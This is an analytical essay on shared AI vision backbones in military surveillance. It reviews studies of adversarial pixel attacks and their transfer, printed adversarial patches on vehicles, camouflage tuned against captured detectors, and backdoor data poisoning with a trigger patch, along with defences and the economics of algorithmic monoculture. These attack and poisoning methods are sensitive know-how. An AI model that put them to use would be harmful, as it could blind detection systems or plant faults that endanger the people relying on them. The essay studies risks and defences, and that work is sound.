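The enemy has a more direct method when classifiers share an unchanged backbone. It can alter an image of a tank until the backbone produces features like those of a bush. This will mislead every classifier on that backbone, even if the enemy knows nothing about the classifiers.

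Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues tested this idea on public backbones in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025). They made faint changes to photographs that disrupted a backbone's features, without using the layers that developers had added for a task. With a small, frozen DINOv2, the changes cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the score for outlining objects in the same photographs from 81.4 to 11.6. Heavy blurring left classification accuracy at 94.5%. A detector that copes well with bad weather or a poor video link may therefore still have no protection against an enemy who knows its backbone.

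### Same backbone, different backbone

The recent study closest to military surveillance uses satellite images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two images of a place and map how the land has changed. They measured success by the damage to the final map. The average success rate was 88.1% when they attacked the model they had used to design the attack, but 4.4% when they attacked a different one.

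Two of the models, BGSNet and CPGNet, shared an encoder, which serves as a backbone. Attacks built on CPGNet succeeded against BGSNet 26.6% of the time, and attacks built on BGSNet succeeded against CPGNet 12.8% of the time. Both rates are well above the average for attacks between different models, but they come from a single pair, and the researchers did not test whether the shared encoder was the cause.

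The six models presumably learned from the same images within each dataset, yet most attacks barely transferred between them. Shared training data seems to explain much of the overlap in ordinary errors, but here it was not enough to make the models vulnerable to the same crafted inputs. Two armies would have to test separately for shared ordinary errors and shared vulnerability to attacks. Yu and colleagues also warn that weak transfer is not evidence of security, because they did not try methods designed to make attacks transfer better.

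Other backbones have shown more transfer. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) used different frozen public backbones in detectors of computer-generated images and attacked them. Attacks transferred between Swin and CLIP about 56% of the time. Attacks built on DINOv2 worked 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin, but DINOv2 strongly resisted attacks built on the others. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same backbone family, though still inconsistent. A buyer therefore can't tell from the names of two backbones how safe the pair would be.

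This uncertainty is also a problem for the attacker. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found it almost impossible to predict whether a particular altered image would fool an unseen model. An enemy that relies on an untested paint pattern to protect a whole battalion could therefore lose it.

Knowing the backbone removes much of an attacker's uncertainty. Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between a target and a stand-in that an attacker might build. An attack that used only the public backbone was nearly as effective as one that used full knowledge of the target. In a test with one backbone, having its weights was at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. Keeping the fine-tuning recipe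 secret may therefore offer little protection once an enemy has identified the backbone.

The study also reports that its backbone attack beat a method that repeatedly queries the target. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the study allowed the rival method only ten queries per image and acknowledges that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

### How much private fine-tuning protects

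An army might try to protect itself by fielding only a version of the public model that it has fine-tuned in secret. Pulfer and colleagues tested this defence by building attacks on three public backbones and trying them on fine-tuned versions. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the attacked models still classified correctly.

| Public backbone | Backbone unchanged | Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Full fine-tuning |
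|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Full fine-tuning defeated most of the attacks, while LoRA gave almost no protection. Developers who look only at accuracy may still choose LoRA, because it was slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning in Inkawhich's radar tests.

Arakelyan and colleagues are less optimistic about full fine-tuning. They found that it greatly weakened attacks built on stand-in models, but they report that attacks built directly on the backbone worked well however the target was tuned. The two studies used different backbones and may also have allowed different changes to the images. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, while Arakelyan and colleagues used smaller collections, including one of pets and one of flowers. Training on fewer images may leave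 a backbone closer to its public version. If so, the less optimistic result is more relevant to armies, many of which have few labelled images of enemy vehicles.

Keeping weights secret also stops protecting an army once an enemy obtains them. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines may carry the fine-tuned detector on its chip, and the enemy can study the detector itself unless the developer has encrypted or erased it. Every other army that uses the same product is then exposed too.

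### From altered pixels to printed patterns

All the attacks described so far changed pixels inside a computer. An enemy in the field usually can't reach the video feed, so it would have to change the tank or its surroundings, which is much harder. Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping an image can undo their attack, and a drone's camera sees a tank at constantly changing distances and angles.

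Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared digital and printed patterns. They had complete knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 model pretrained on MS COCO and fine-tuned on overhead images of cars. Digitally adding a designed pattern to the car's roof lowered the detector's average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%. A random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20.0%, so much of the drop came simply from covering the roof. The designed pattern's advantage was clearer in the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random pattern.

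They then printed the patterns and filmed real cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its usual level, although some tests in a car park showed a smaller effect. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score about 0.18 to 0.31. The operator would not see it if the system showed only detections above 0.5, but might if the threshold were 0.3.

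The best arrangement also differed between the digital and outdoor tests. In the digital test, patterns on the ground around the car reduced confidence most, by 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better because the camera could see it more consistently. An enemy that tested only on a computer might therefore choose the wrong design. The digital and physical effects were measured differently, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much of the effect is lost when the patterns are printed.

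Woo and Lee designed and tested the patterns on the same detector. An attack on two armies would also have to work on the second army's detector, despite the effects of printing, distance and changing light. The pattern would lose some effectiveness at each stage, so printed patterns made in the same way would probably transfer less often than digital tests suggest.

### Decoys and camouflage tested on one system

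An enemy that captures a drone can use the drone's detector to improve its camouflage by trial and error. It can film a tank under many different nets, run the detector on the footage and keep the net that hides the tank best. The other side sees none of these trials. A free public detector is a less exact substitute, but the enemy can start practising on it before the war begins.

Suppose each camouflage design has a 5% chance of defeating a given detector. The enemy needs to try about 45 designs to have a 90% chance of finding one that works. If two armies use the same detector, the same 45 trials are enough for both. If their detectors are unrelated, a design has a 0.25% chance of defeating both, and the enemy needs about 920 trials and a copy of each detector. This calculation assumes that a design that defeats one detector is no more likely than any other to defeat the second. That overstates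 the protection from using different detectors, because a net that hides most of a tank will hide it from many detectors. An enemy that uses an optimisation program would also need fewer physical trials.

How much sharing matters depends on how the disguise works. An inflatable tank that looks real to a person will probably fool most daylight detectors, whoever made them, because it copies the shape they have all learned. Thick nets and smoke remove information that every camera needs. A printed pattern that looks meaningless to a person relies on the quirks of particular networks. Using different detectors should therefore protect two armies best against printed patterns and least against a good inflatable tank.

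Sharing also gives an enemy more reason to develop attacks. A pattern that fools only one army's drones may not be worth printing for a whole brigade, but if it fooled several armies' drones, it could justify months of research.

### Poisoned data and AutoDetect

An enemy can also try to plant a fault in detectors before they are fielded. Poisoning means tampering with training data so that models learn something false. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning meant to make a model err when it sees a trigger, such as a small printed square, and behave normally otherwise. If several firms train on the same poisoned dataset, the same trigger could work on all their products, even if their architectures differ.

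In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on military vehicles. The study comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO and has the same lead author as the European detector benchmark. The team built a dataset called MilCivVeh from public sources, with 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images, changed the labels in those images to "military truck", and fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 on this data. They counted the attack as successful when a detector mistook another vehicle for a military truck in a test image with the patch.

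The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. With 20% of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time on YOLOv10. With 30%, its highest success rates were 28.9% on YOLOv3 and 39.4% on YOLOv10, and with 40% they were 52.2% and 49.5%. At its most successful, the attack also lowered YOLOv3's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, from 94.2% to 71.5% on clean images, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

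It isn't clear that the patch caused the errors, because the poisoned detectors were often just as likely to mistake other vehicles for military trucks in images without it. The many wrong labels may simply have trained them to classify other vehicles as military trucks. The result is therefore better evidence that bad labels do harm than that an enemy could plant a reliable hidden trigger.

On this evidence, poisoning a very large collection looks difficult for an outsider. Altering 30 per cent of Ukraine's Avengers collection, which has more than 5 million frames, would mean changing at least 1.5 million. A rare vehicle would be an easier target. If the collection had only 1,000 images of a new missile launcher, an attacker might need to alter just 300 for the same share. Someone inside a labelling company could do this more easily than a hacker, since changing labels is part of the job.

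Liezenga and colleagues also developed AutoDetect, a filter that checks images for patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder has learned from ordinary photographs, it tends to rebuild an artificial patch badly. AutoDetect measures the error in every small square of the image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high.

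The AutoDetect filter's score is the probability that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect scored 0.941 and PAD, an existing method, scored 0.902. On MS COCO, AutoDetect scored 0.965 and PAD scored 0.633. AutoDetect was trained only on MS COCO and needed just 99 clean images to adapt to military vehicles, so armies with little data of their own could use it.

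AutoDetect performs poorly on small patches. On MS COCO, patches 10 pixels wide reduced its score to 0.503, no better than guessing. The researchers doubt that such small patches could poison a model effectively, but the most successful attack on YOLOv10 with 30% of the data poisoned used a patch of that size. The wrong labels may have caused that result too.

The tests were also easier than real use, because half the images contained a patch. If 1,000 of 100,000 images were poisoned, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones would flag 900 poisoned images and 9,900 clean ones. Someone would have to check all 10,800. MilCivVeh is small, contains mostly large vehicles seen from the ground, and has only digital patches, so the researchers call for larger and more representative military datasets.

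Contaminated weights are harder to inspect than contaminated images. A filter like AutoDetect needs the training images, and a developer who downloads a pretrained backbone may never see them. The yellow-square experiment by Salman and colleagues suggests that a mark planted during pretraining can still affect models after different users fine-tune them.

### Whether commercial foundation models make military systems easier to attack

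Khlaaf and colleagues argue that adopting commercial foundation models gives an enemy more ways to attack military systems. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web material, where research has shown that an attacker can plant malicious examples. Many people also label data or rate a model's answers, and any of them could introduce a fault, deliberately or by accident. Armed forces normally require traceability, meaning a record of every component and development step, which commercial models lack. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that armed forces may need to keep their models separate from commercial ones.

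It also claims that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, so that an enemy could bypass fine-tuning and other safeguards. The vision experiments do not support a claim this broad. Most of the satellite attacks failed on other models, and full fine-tuning stopped most attacks in tests by Pulfer and colleagues. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that an army gives the enemy a good model to practise on if it leaves a public backbone unchanged or changes it only lightly.

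The point about traceability is stronger, because an army that doesn't know which backbone its detector uses can't tell whether the enemy can download that backbone or whether a newly discovered fault affects its own weapons. A record of components wouldn't prevent attacks, but it would show who needed to respond.

Khlaaf and colleagues accept that purely military models would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe a model's outputs might use them to reconstruct it. A military model would at least not be free to download, but if every member of an alliance adopted the same one, a single captured copy would expose them all. Keeping its model secret and using a different model from its allies protect an army in different ways, and it can do one without the other.

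Adding another kind of sensor is probably a better defence against a printed pattern than changing the network. Paint that disguises an object from a daylight camera may have little effect on a thermal image, and radar does not detect colour. To get past all three sensors, an enemy would need a decoy with a convincing shape, temperature and radar echo, which would cost more and take longer to move. Small, cheap drones can't always carry several sensors, though, so this defence suits fixed posts and larger aircraft better.

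Rapid retraining limits how long a disguise stays useful. An army might need only a week to collect images of a new pattern and update its detectors, as Zvook's team does for the sound of a new weapon. But the week starts only when somebody notices the pattern, and a tank that the software has missed doesn't appear on anyone's screen. Retraining also gives the enemy some influence over the data. It could park decoys where drones will film them, and if annotators labeled them as tanks, the next update would be poisoned without anyone breaking into a computer.

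A common supplier can send a defence to every customer as soon as it has one. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on attacked images. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that classifiers trained this way became sensitive to similar changes, even when their architectures differed. Simple attacks then transferred between them about as well as attacks designed to transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that attacks transferred best when both the attacker's model and the target had been adversarially trained.

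In an invented example, hardening cuts an attack's success against one army's detector from 90% to 40%, but raises the chance that a successful attack also works on an ally's detector from 5% to 60%. The attack would then defeat both detectors 24% of the time, up from 4.5%. Each army would be safer on its own but less able to rely on the other. If the chance of a successful attack also working on the ally's detector rose only slightly, both armies would gain. A supplier that hardens its detectors should therefore test whether attacks on one customer's model also work on the others, as well as testing each model separately. Distributing a filter like AutoDetect is less of a concern, because the filter checks training images and doesn't require the customers' detectors to become more alike.

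## What sharing gains and what it costs

Suppose five allied forces each have a 2% chance of a fault that makes their detector classify a certain civilian vehicle, say a minibus with a roof rack, as a military one. If each force has its own detector and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one force has the fault is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), and the chance that all five have it is about 3 in a billion (0.02⁵). If all five share one system, both chances are 2%. The expected number of affected forces is 0.1 either way (5 × 0.02).

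Sharing leaves the average number of forces with a given fault unchanged, but makes it less likely that at least one force has the fault and far more likely that all of them do. Whether this is better depends on how harm grows with the number of forces affected and how soon someone notices the fault.

### When it is worse for every force to fail at once

If one force misreads minibuses, drivers may be able to take roads through another force's sector, and an ally can take over the checks. Neither remedy works if all five forces misread them. Suppose each system has a 2% chance of this fault, and the harm grows with the square of the number of affected forces, so that five do 25 times as much harm as one. Counting the harm from one affected force as 1, the expected harm is about 0.11 if the forces use separate systems that fail independently and 0.5 (0.02 × 25) if they share one.

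The first failure can also do most of the harm. One strike on a full minibus could end a ceasefire or turn a whole population against the alliance, and a second might add little to the damage. The relevant figure is then the chance that at least one force has the fault, and by that measure the common system is nearly five times safer. If each affected force adds the same amount of harm, the two arrangements cause equal harm on average.

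Missed targets are different because one ally can detect what another misses. Where several forces watch the same ground and exchange alerts, a tank gets through only if all of them miss it, so a fault they share is clearly worse than separate faults. A shared service carries the same risk. In November 2026, according to CNA, Ukraine reported disrupted access to SpaceX along the entire front line, so units there presumably couldn't use a neighbouring unit's connection instead.

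A fault causes misreadings only until somebody finds and repairs it, so the number of affected forces also differs from the number of misread vehicles. Suppose operators report one misreading in ten, and the supplier repairs every copy as soon as it receives a report. A fault will cause ten misreadings on average, whether one force has it or five do. The expected number of misreadings is 0.2 with a common system (0.02 × 10) and 1 with five separate systems (5 × 0.02 × 10), because each faulty detector has to be discovered separately.

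Separate systems can make up this difference if the forces compare results, because an ally's correct label draws attention to the error. If comparison led operators to report half of all misreadings, each fault would cause only two misreadings, and separate systems would also come to 0.2. Allies gain much less from buying different detectors if they never compare the results.

### How a more accurate ranking can make both users worse off

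Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a common system can be the wrong choice even if it is more accurate than anything its users would build alone. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate vendor ranking that is identical for every buyer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

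In an invented example, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. A private ranking puts the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The vendor's ranking puts her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table gives the chance that each firm hires her.

| Firm 1's ranking | Firm 2's ranking | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | One of them hires her |
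|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Vendor's | Private | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Vendor's | Vendor's | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

If both firms use the vendor's list, they miss the excellent candidate whenever she is ranked last, which happens 15% of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, they both miss her 12% of the time, because the first firm overlooks her in 40% of cases and the second, choosing between the remaining two candidates, overlooks her in 30% of those.

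Each firm still has a reason to buy the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does. Buying raises its chance from 44% to 50.5% if the other firm uses a private ranking, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if the other has bought too. So both firms buy it and end up worse off than if the vendor had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all the traffic. In the example, the best result comes when one firm uses the vendor's accurate ranking and the other uses an independent one.

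The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower with the shared ranking. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, there is always some shared ranking that is more accurate than the firms' separate rankings but lowers the total. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model, sharing does no harm, and a firm sometimes does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

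The hiring model fits some targeting decisions quite well. Suppose two drones have one warhead each and can see three vehicles, one of them a missile launcher. If the first drone attacks the vehicle at the top of its list and the second attacks the best one left, the figures in the table apply unchanged.

Most recognition differs from hiring in the model. A detector usually judges each vehicle separately against a threshold, so it can report several tanks at once. A tank that one ally detects also stays visible to the others. The firms have to fill their posts, but a force that doubts a label can hold its fire. Allies can also agree more easily than competing firms that one of them will keep an independent system, though governments that buy separately may never discuss it.

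The reassuring results about the size of this effect in hiring don't carry over to war. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms free to choose between shared and independent rankings end up with at least half the best possible total value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which derives a bound for a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such ratios are meaningless when a choice can have negative value. They can construct cases in which the best total is positive but the total with the shared algorithm is negative. An attack on a minibus has a large negative value, so we can learn little from these bounds about the worst that a shared targeting system could do.

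### Civilians whom every force misreads

The total number of errors doesn't show who suffers them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, use the term "systemic exclusion" for cases in which the same people lose out in many decisions. An applicant rejected under one employer's odd rule can apply to another, but may have nowhere else to go if every employer uses the same algorithm. In the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel adds that people's mistakes usually vary, while models trained on the same dataset could wrongly reject the same person repeatedly.

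Creel and Hellman object to this even when the people excluded don't belong to a recognised social group. That matters for targeting because the drivers of one kind of minibus may have nothing else in common. But shared errors sometimes affect one social group more than others. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a test in which three models and two dermatologists assessed 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, the models were all correct or all wrong more often than expected by chance, while on lighter skin this happened slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no such difference. In a war zone, a type of vehicle, a style of clothing or a way of carrying tools could be common in one community and rare in the next.

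Suppose that 50 kinds of civilian vehicle each carry the 2% risk from the first example. If the five forces share a common system, we should expect all of them to misread one kind. If they use separate systems, we should expect nearly five kinds to be misread, almost always by only one force each. The total risk is the same, but with a common system it falls entirely on the drivers of one kind of vehicle.

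Unlike a job applicant, who needs only one employer to say yes, a driver needs every force to identify the vehicle correctly. A minibus that crosses all five sectors has a 9.6% chance of meeting at least one faulty detector if the sectors use separate systems, and 2% if they share one. Before anybody knows where the faults are, a driver who travels widely should prefer the shared system. But if that system has a fault, the drivers it affects have no safe route and may remain in danger on every journey until someone repairs it.

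This changes which remedies make sense. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel would have each firm add some randomness to its decisions, so that an applicant the algorithm would reject sometimes gets through. That would be dangerous in targeting. If one of five equally accurate detectors misreads the minibus and each checkpoint picks a detector at random, the minibus has an 89% chance of being misread at least once in ten checkpoints (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Requiring several different detectors to agree before an attack would protect the driver much better, but would also let more real targets escape.

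Creel's moral argument applies to military perception better than her remedy does. She draws on contractualism, the view that a system is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm excludes can reasonably reject it if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. An alliance that used one detector everywhere would therefore owe the minibus drivers a justification if it could have afforded a second check and didn't add one. Using one detector would be easier to justify if the only alternative were five worse detectors, which would put more people at risk.

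### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan think the exclusion objection fails even in hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A person one firm rejects may be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm has already hired someone else. Varied algorithms would get more people hired if every firm hired all applicants above a fixed score, but that assumes extra jobs.

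Targeting resembles the case Hedden and Raghavan set aside. No fixed number of vehicles has to count as hostile, and two forces can both misread the same minibus. (Commanders might create something like a fixed number by demanding a set number of targets each day.) Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that monoculture may exclude more people where such limits don't exist, as in film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They also leave medicine and criminal justice to later work because those fields have a different structure. Their main reply to the exclusion objection therefore doesn't work for a shared targeting system, though the lower chance that any force has the fault still counts in its favour.

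Critics also answer that research should follow the person being judged instead of the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes most earlier research for taking the employer's point of view, even though an applicant's prospects depend on the decisions of many employers together. Similarly, each army could test its own detector, find an acceptable error rate and never learn that all the detectors' errors fell on the same few vehicles.

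Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a single algorithm is easier to game. They reply that someone facing many algorithms can still concentrate on one, and that an average of several algorithms is harder to fool. An enemy raiding party could likewise prepare only for the army whose sector it plans to cross. An enemy planning to move along the whole front would have to fool every detector there, so different detectors would hinder it more than the raiding party.

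Critics also object that several algorithms with independent errors contain more information than one, so a varied system should usually choose better. Hedden and Raghavan accept this if the single algorithm is no better than the others. They propose combining the many algorithms into a single ensemble and giving it to everybody.

Simulations with 1,000 candidates tested this. The candidates' true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimate of it had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used one ordinary estimate.

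The simulated errors were independent, which is unlikely for detectors. Averaging five independent estimates would cut the error from 0.5 to about 0.22, but if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.44, the average would still be off by about 0.37. Many drones also couldn't run five networks, although a ground station could. A stronger objection is that Hedden and Raghavan scored each arrangement by the average quality of the people hired. An ensemble can score higher on that measure and still leave every force that shares it making the remaining errors on the same scenes.

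The objection they find most compelling is that if everyone relies on the same information, an unlucky early result can make everyone give up on a good option. Suppose a new way of finding camouflaged tanks is better than the old one, but has a 20% chance of doing badly in a first trial. If five armies rely on a single trial, there is a 20% chance that all of them drop the method. If each army runs its own trial, the chance that all five drop it is 0.03%, and an army that keeps it can later show the others that it works.

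Hedden and Raghavan prove that if users always take the option that currently looks best, then over a long enough time a single shared pool of information is more likely than several separate ones to leave society wrong about which option is best. But pooling can also help. In a simulation of repeated hiring, firms that began with everyone's information combined made better choices over time than firms that began with separate information, and society learned who the best candidates were about equally well in both cases. For armies, this suggests running separate trials and then exchanging the results, which they can do without fielding the same detector.

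### One good system or two weaker ones

The case for sharing is strongest when sharing makes the common system much more accurate. A joint collection of images can cover more places and seasons than any one army could film. A single supplier can afford more testing and can send one fix to everybody. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to find when every outcome can be traced to one algorithm. Sharing also makes it easier for allies to work together, and a mature product is useful immediately. According to CNA, NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had yet to find anything that could combine such varied data as flexibly as Maven Smart System.

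Suppose a shared system errs on 5% of scenes, while two separately developed systems each err on 10%. The table compares the shared system with the separate pair for three values of κ, which measures how much the pair's errors agree beyond chance.

| Arrangement | Both forces wrong | Only one wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common system, 5% error | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Two systems, 10% error each, κ = 0 | 1% | 18% | 19% |
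| Two systems, 10% error each, κ = 0.44 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Two systems, 10% error each, κ = 0.7 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 12.7% |

At a κ of 0.44, both arrangements fail jointly about 5% of the time, but each force is wrong twice as often with separate systems. If the forces act alone, the chance that at least one of them misreads a civilian vehicle is 15% with separate systems, compared with 5% with the common system.

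When the two systems disagree, an officer has a warning and can look again or ask for another sensor. They disagree in 10% of all scenes, which is two-thirds of the 15% where at least one system is wrong. But even if officers settled every disagreement correctly, both systems would still be wrong together in 5% of all scenes. With a κ of 0.44, the pair therefore needs perfect human judgement just to match the common system.

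A pair that differed in training data and sensors could do better. With a κ of 0.3, both systems would be wrong on 3.7% of scenes, so good checking could bring the pair's error below that of the common system. If the separate systems differed only in architecture, the civilian evidence suggests a κ of 0.6 to 0.8. Both would then be wrong on 6.4% to 8.2% of scenes, and the common system would have the lower error rate.

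The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that sharing halves the error rate. If the common system erred on 8% of scenes, two separate systems would have fewer joint failures at any κ below about 0.78. The table also covers only ordinary scenes, and doesn't account for an enemy that had studied the common detector and could raise its error rate for both forces with the same disguise.

### National platforms built on common parts

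Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. European plans for national command platforms would also break up a supplier's dominance, though for reasons of control. This may do little to reduce shared errors if the new platforms' detectors are built from the same images and backbones.

Suppose the five forces in the earlier example, each with a 2% risk of the fault, now have national systems, but half of that risk comes from a dataset they all use and half from each country's own work. The chance that all five systems have the fault is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the dataset. This is half the 2% risk of a single common system, but millions of times higher than the 3 in a billion for independent ones. If the dataset accounted for nine-tenths of the risk, the chance would be about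 1.8%, and having separate national systems would offer almost no protection against this fault.

Commercial AI products from different suppliers can often fail on the same inputs. A study led by Rishi Bommasani and described by Stanford HAI tested nine models from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It used three models each for text, images and speech, and 1.7 million examples in all. In each set, all three models were right or all three were wrong more often than their individual accuracy would predict. The researchers couldn't say whether shared data or shared models caused this, because the companies don't disclose what their products are built from. Some examples may also have been hard for any model.

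The study also found that improving one product helped less than expected. When a model improved, most of the cases it newly got right were ones that other companies' models already handled correctly. Similarly, an army that improved its national detector might find many more tanks, but few that its allies were also missing.

National platforms can still be worth having for other reasons. A country that controls its own software can set its own thresholds, delay a suspicious update and keep its systems running if a foreign supplier withdraws. It could also put two unrelated detectors on one platform, which may do more to prevent joint errors than putting related detectors on two platforms. A government that wants variety should therefore require it in the detector contract, for example by specifying that some training images must be ones its allies' suppliers have not used.

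### Training several models from one dataset

Armies may not have enough data to build entirely separate datasets. In a November 2026 paper, Cohen and colleagues ask whether several accurate models trained on one dataset can fail together about as rarely as models trained on separate datasets. They call a method "monoculture-robust" if it achieves this. They measure success by the probability that all the models get a given input wrong.

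The simplest method is to divide the data among the models. If a model trained on a random sample of a certain size misreads a vehicle with probability q, then t models trained on separate samples of that size all misread it with probability qᵗ. With q at 10%, three models would all fail only 0.1% of the time. But dividing a fixed amount of data gives each model a smaller sample, which raises q. Theory suggests that when some rule in the model family is perfectly accurate, two models trained on random halves can still have a lower joint failure rate than the worst-case error rate of one model trained on all the data.

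The other method trains every model on the whole dataset but gives each a new random seed. This works if the training process is replicable, meaning that with the seed held fixed it nearly always gives the same answer on different samples. If two samples lead to different answers with probability ρ at most, and q is below one half, then for most datasets

probability that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

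With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, the limit for k models is 0.3ᵏ. For five models that is 0.24%, far below the 10% for a single model. For two it is 9%, only slightly below the single-model figure, though the true value could be lower. The data needed for replicable training grows at least roughly with 1/ρ², so reducing ρ from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many examples. Cohen and colleagues accept that dividing the data is usually more practical unless the user needs replicability for another reason.

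Neither method can supply an example that the dataset lacks. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a certain farm vehicle, and a model that has never trained on one always misreads it. Five armies have 1,000 images each. If they all train on the combined 5,000, there is a 0.7% chance that the collection contains no such vehicle and all five fail. If each trains only on its own images, the chance that all five fail is still 0.7%, but each army's chance of failing rises to 37%. This is consistent with the paper's lower bound, which shows that for some inputs only more data will make joint failure rarer.

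The results are purely theoretical so far. They cover decisions between two labels and assume that the training examples are drawn at random from the same conditions the models will face. A change in enemy camouflage or a move from summer to winter breaks that assumption. Splitting a summer collection in half does not fix this, because both halves still show only summer. The theory also assumes correct labels, and Cohen and colleagues note that wrong labels could make models fail together.

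An alliance could test the idea on footage it already has by training one set of detectors on all the flights and another on separate groups of flights, then comparing individual and joint misses on a region that neither set had used. Dividing the data at random makes sense when models fail because of chance in training. For rare vehicles, the farm example suggests giving every army all the available images and seeking variety elsewhere, such as in the sensors.
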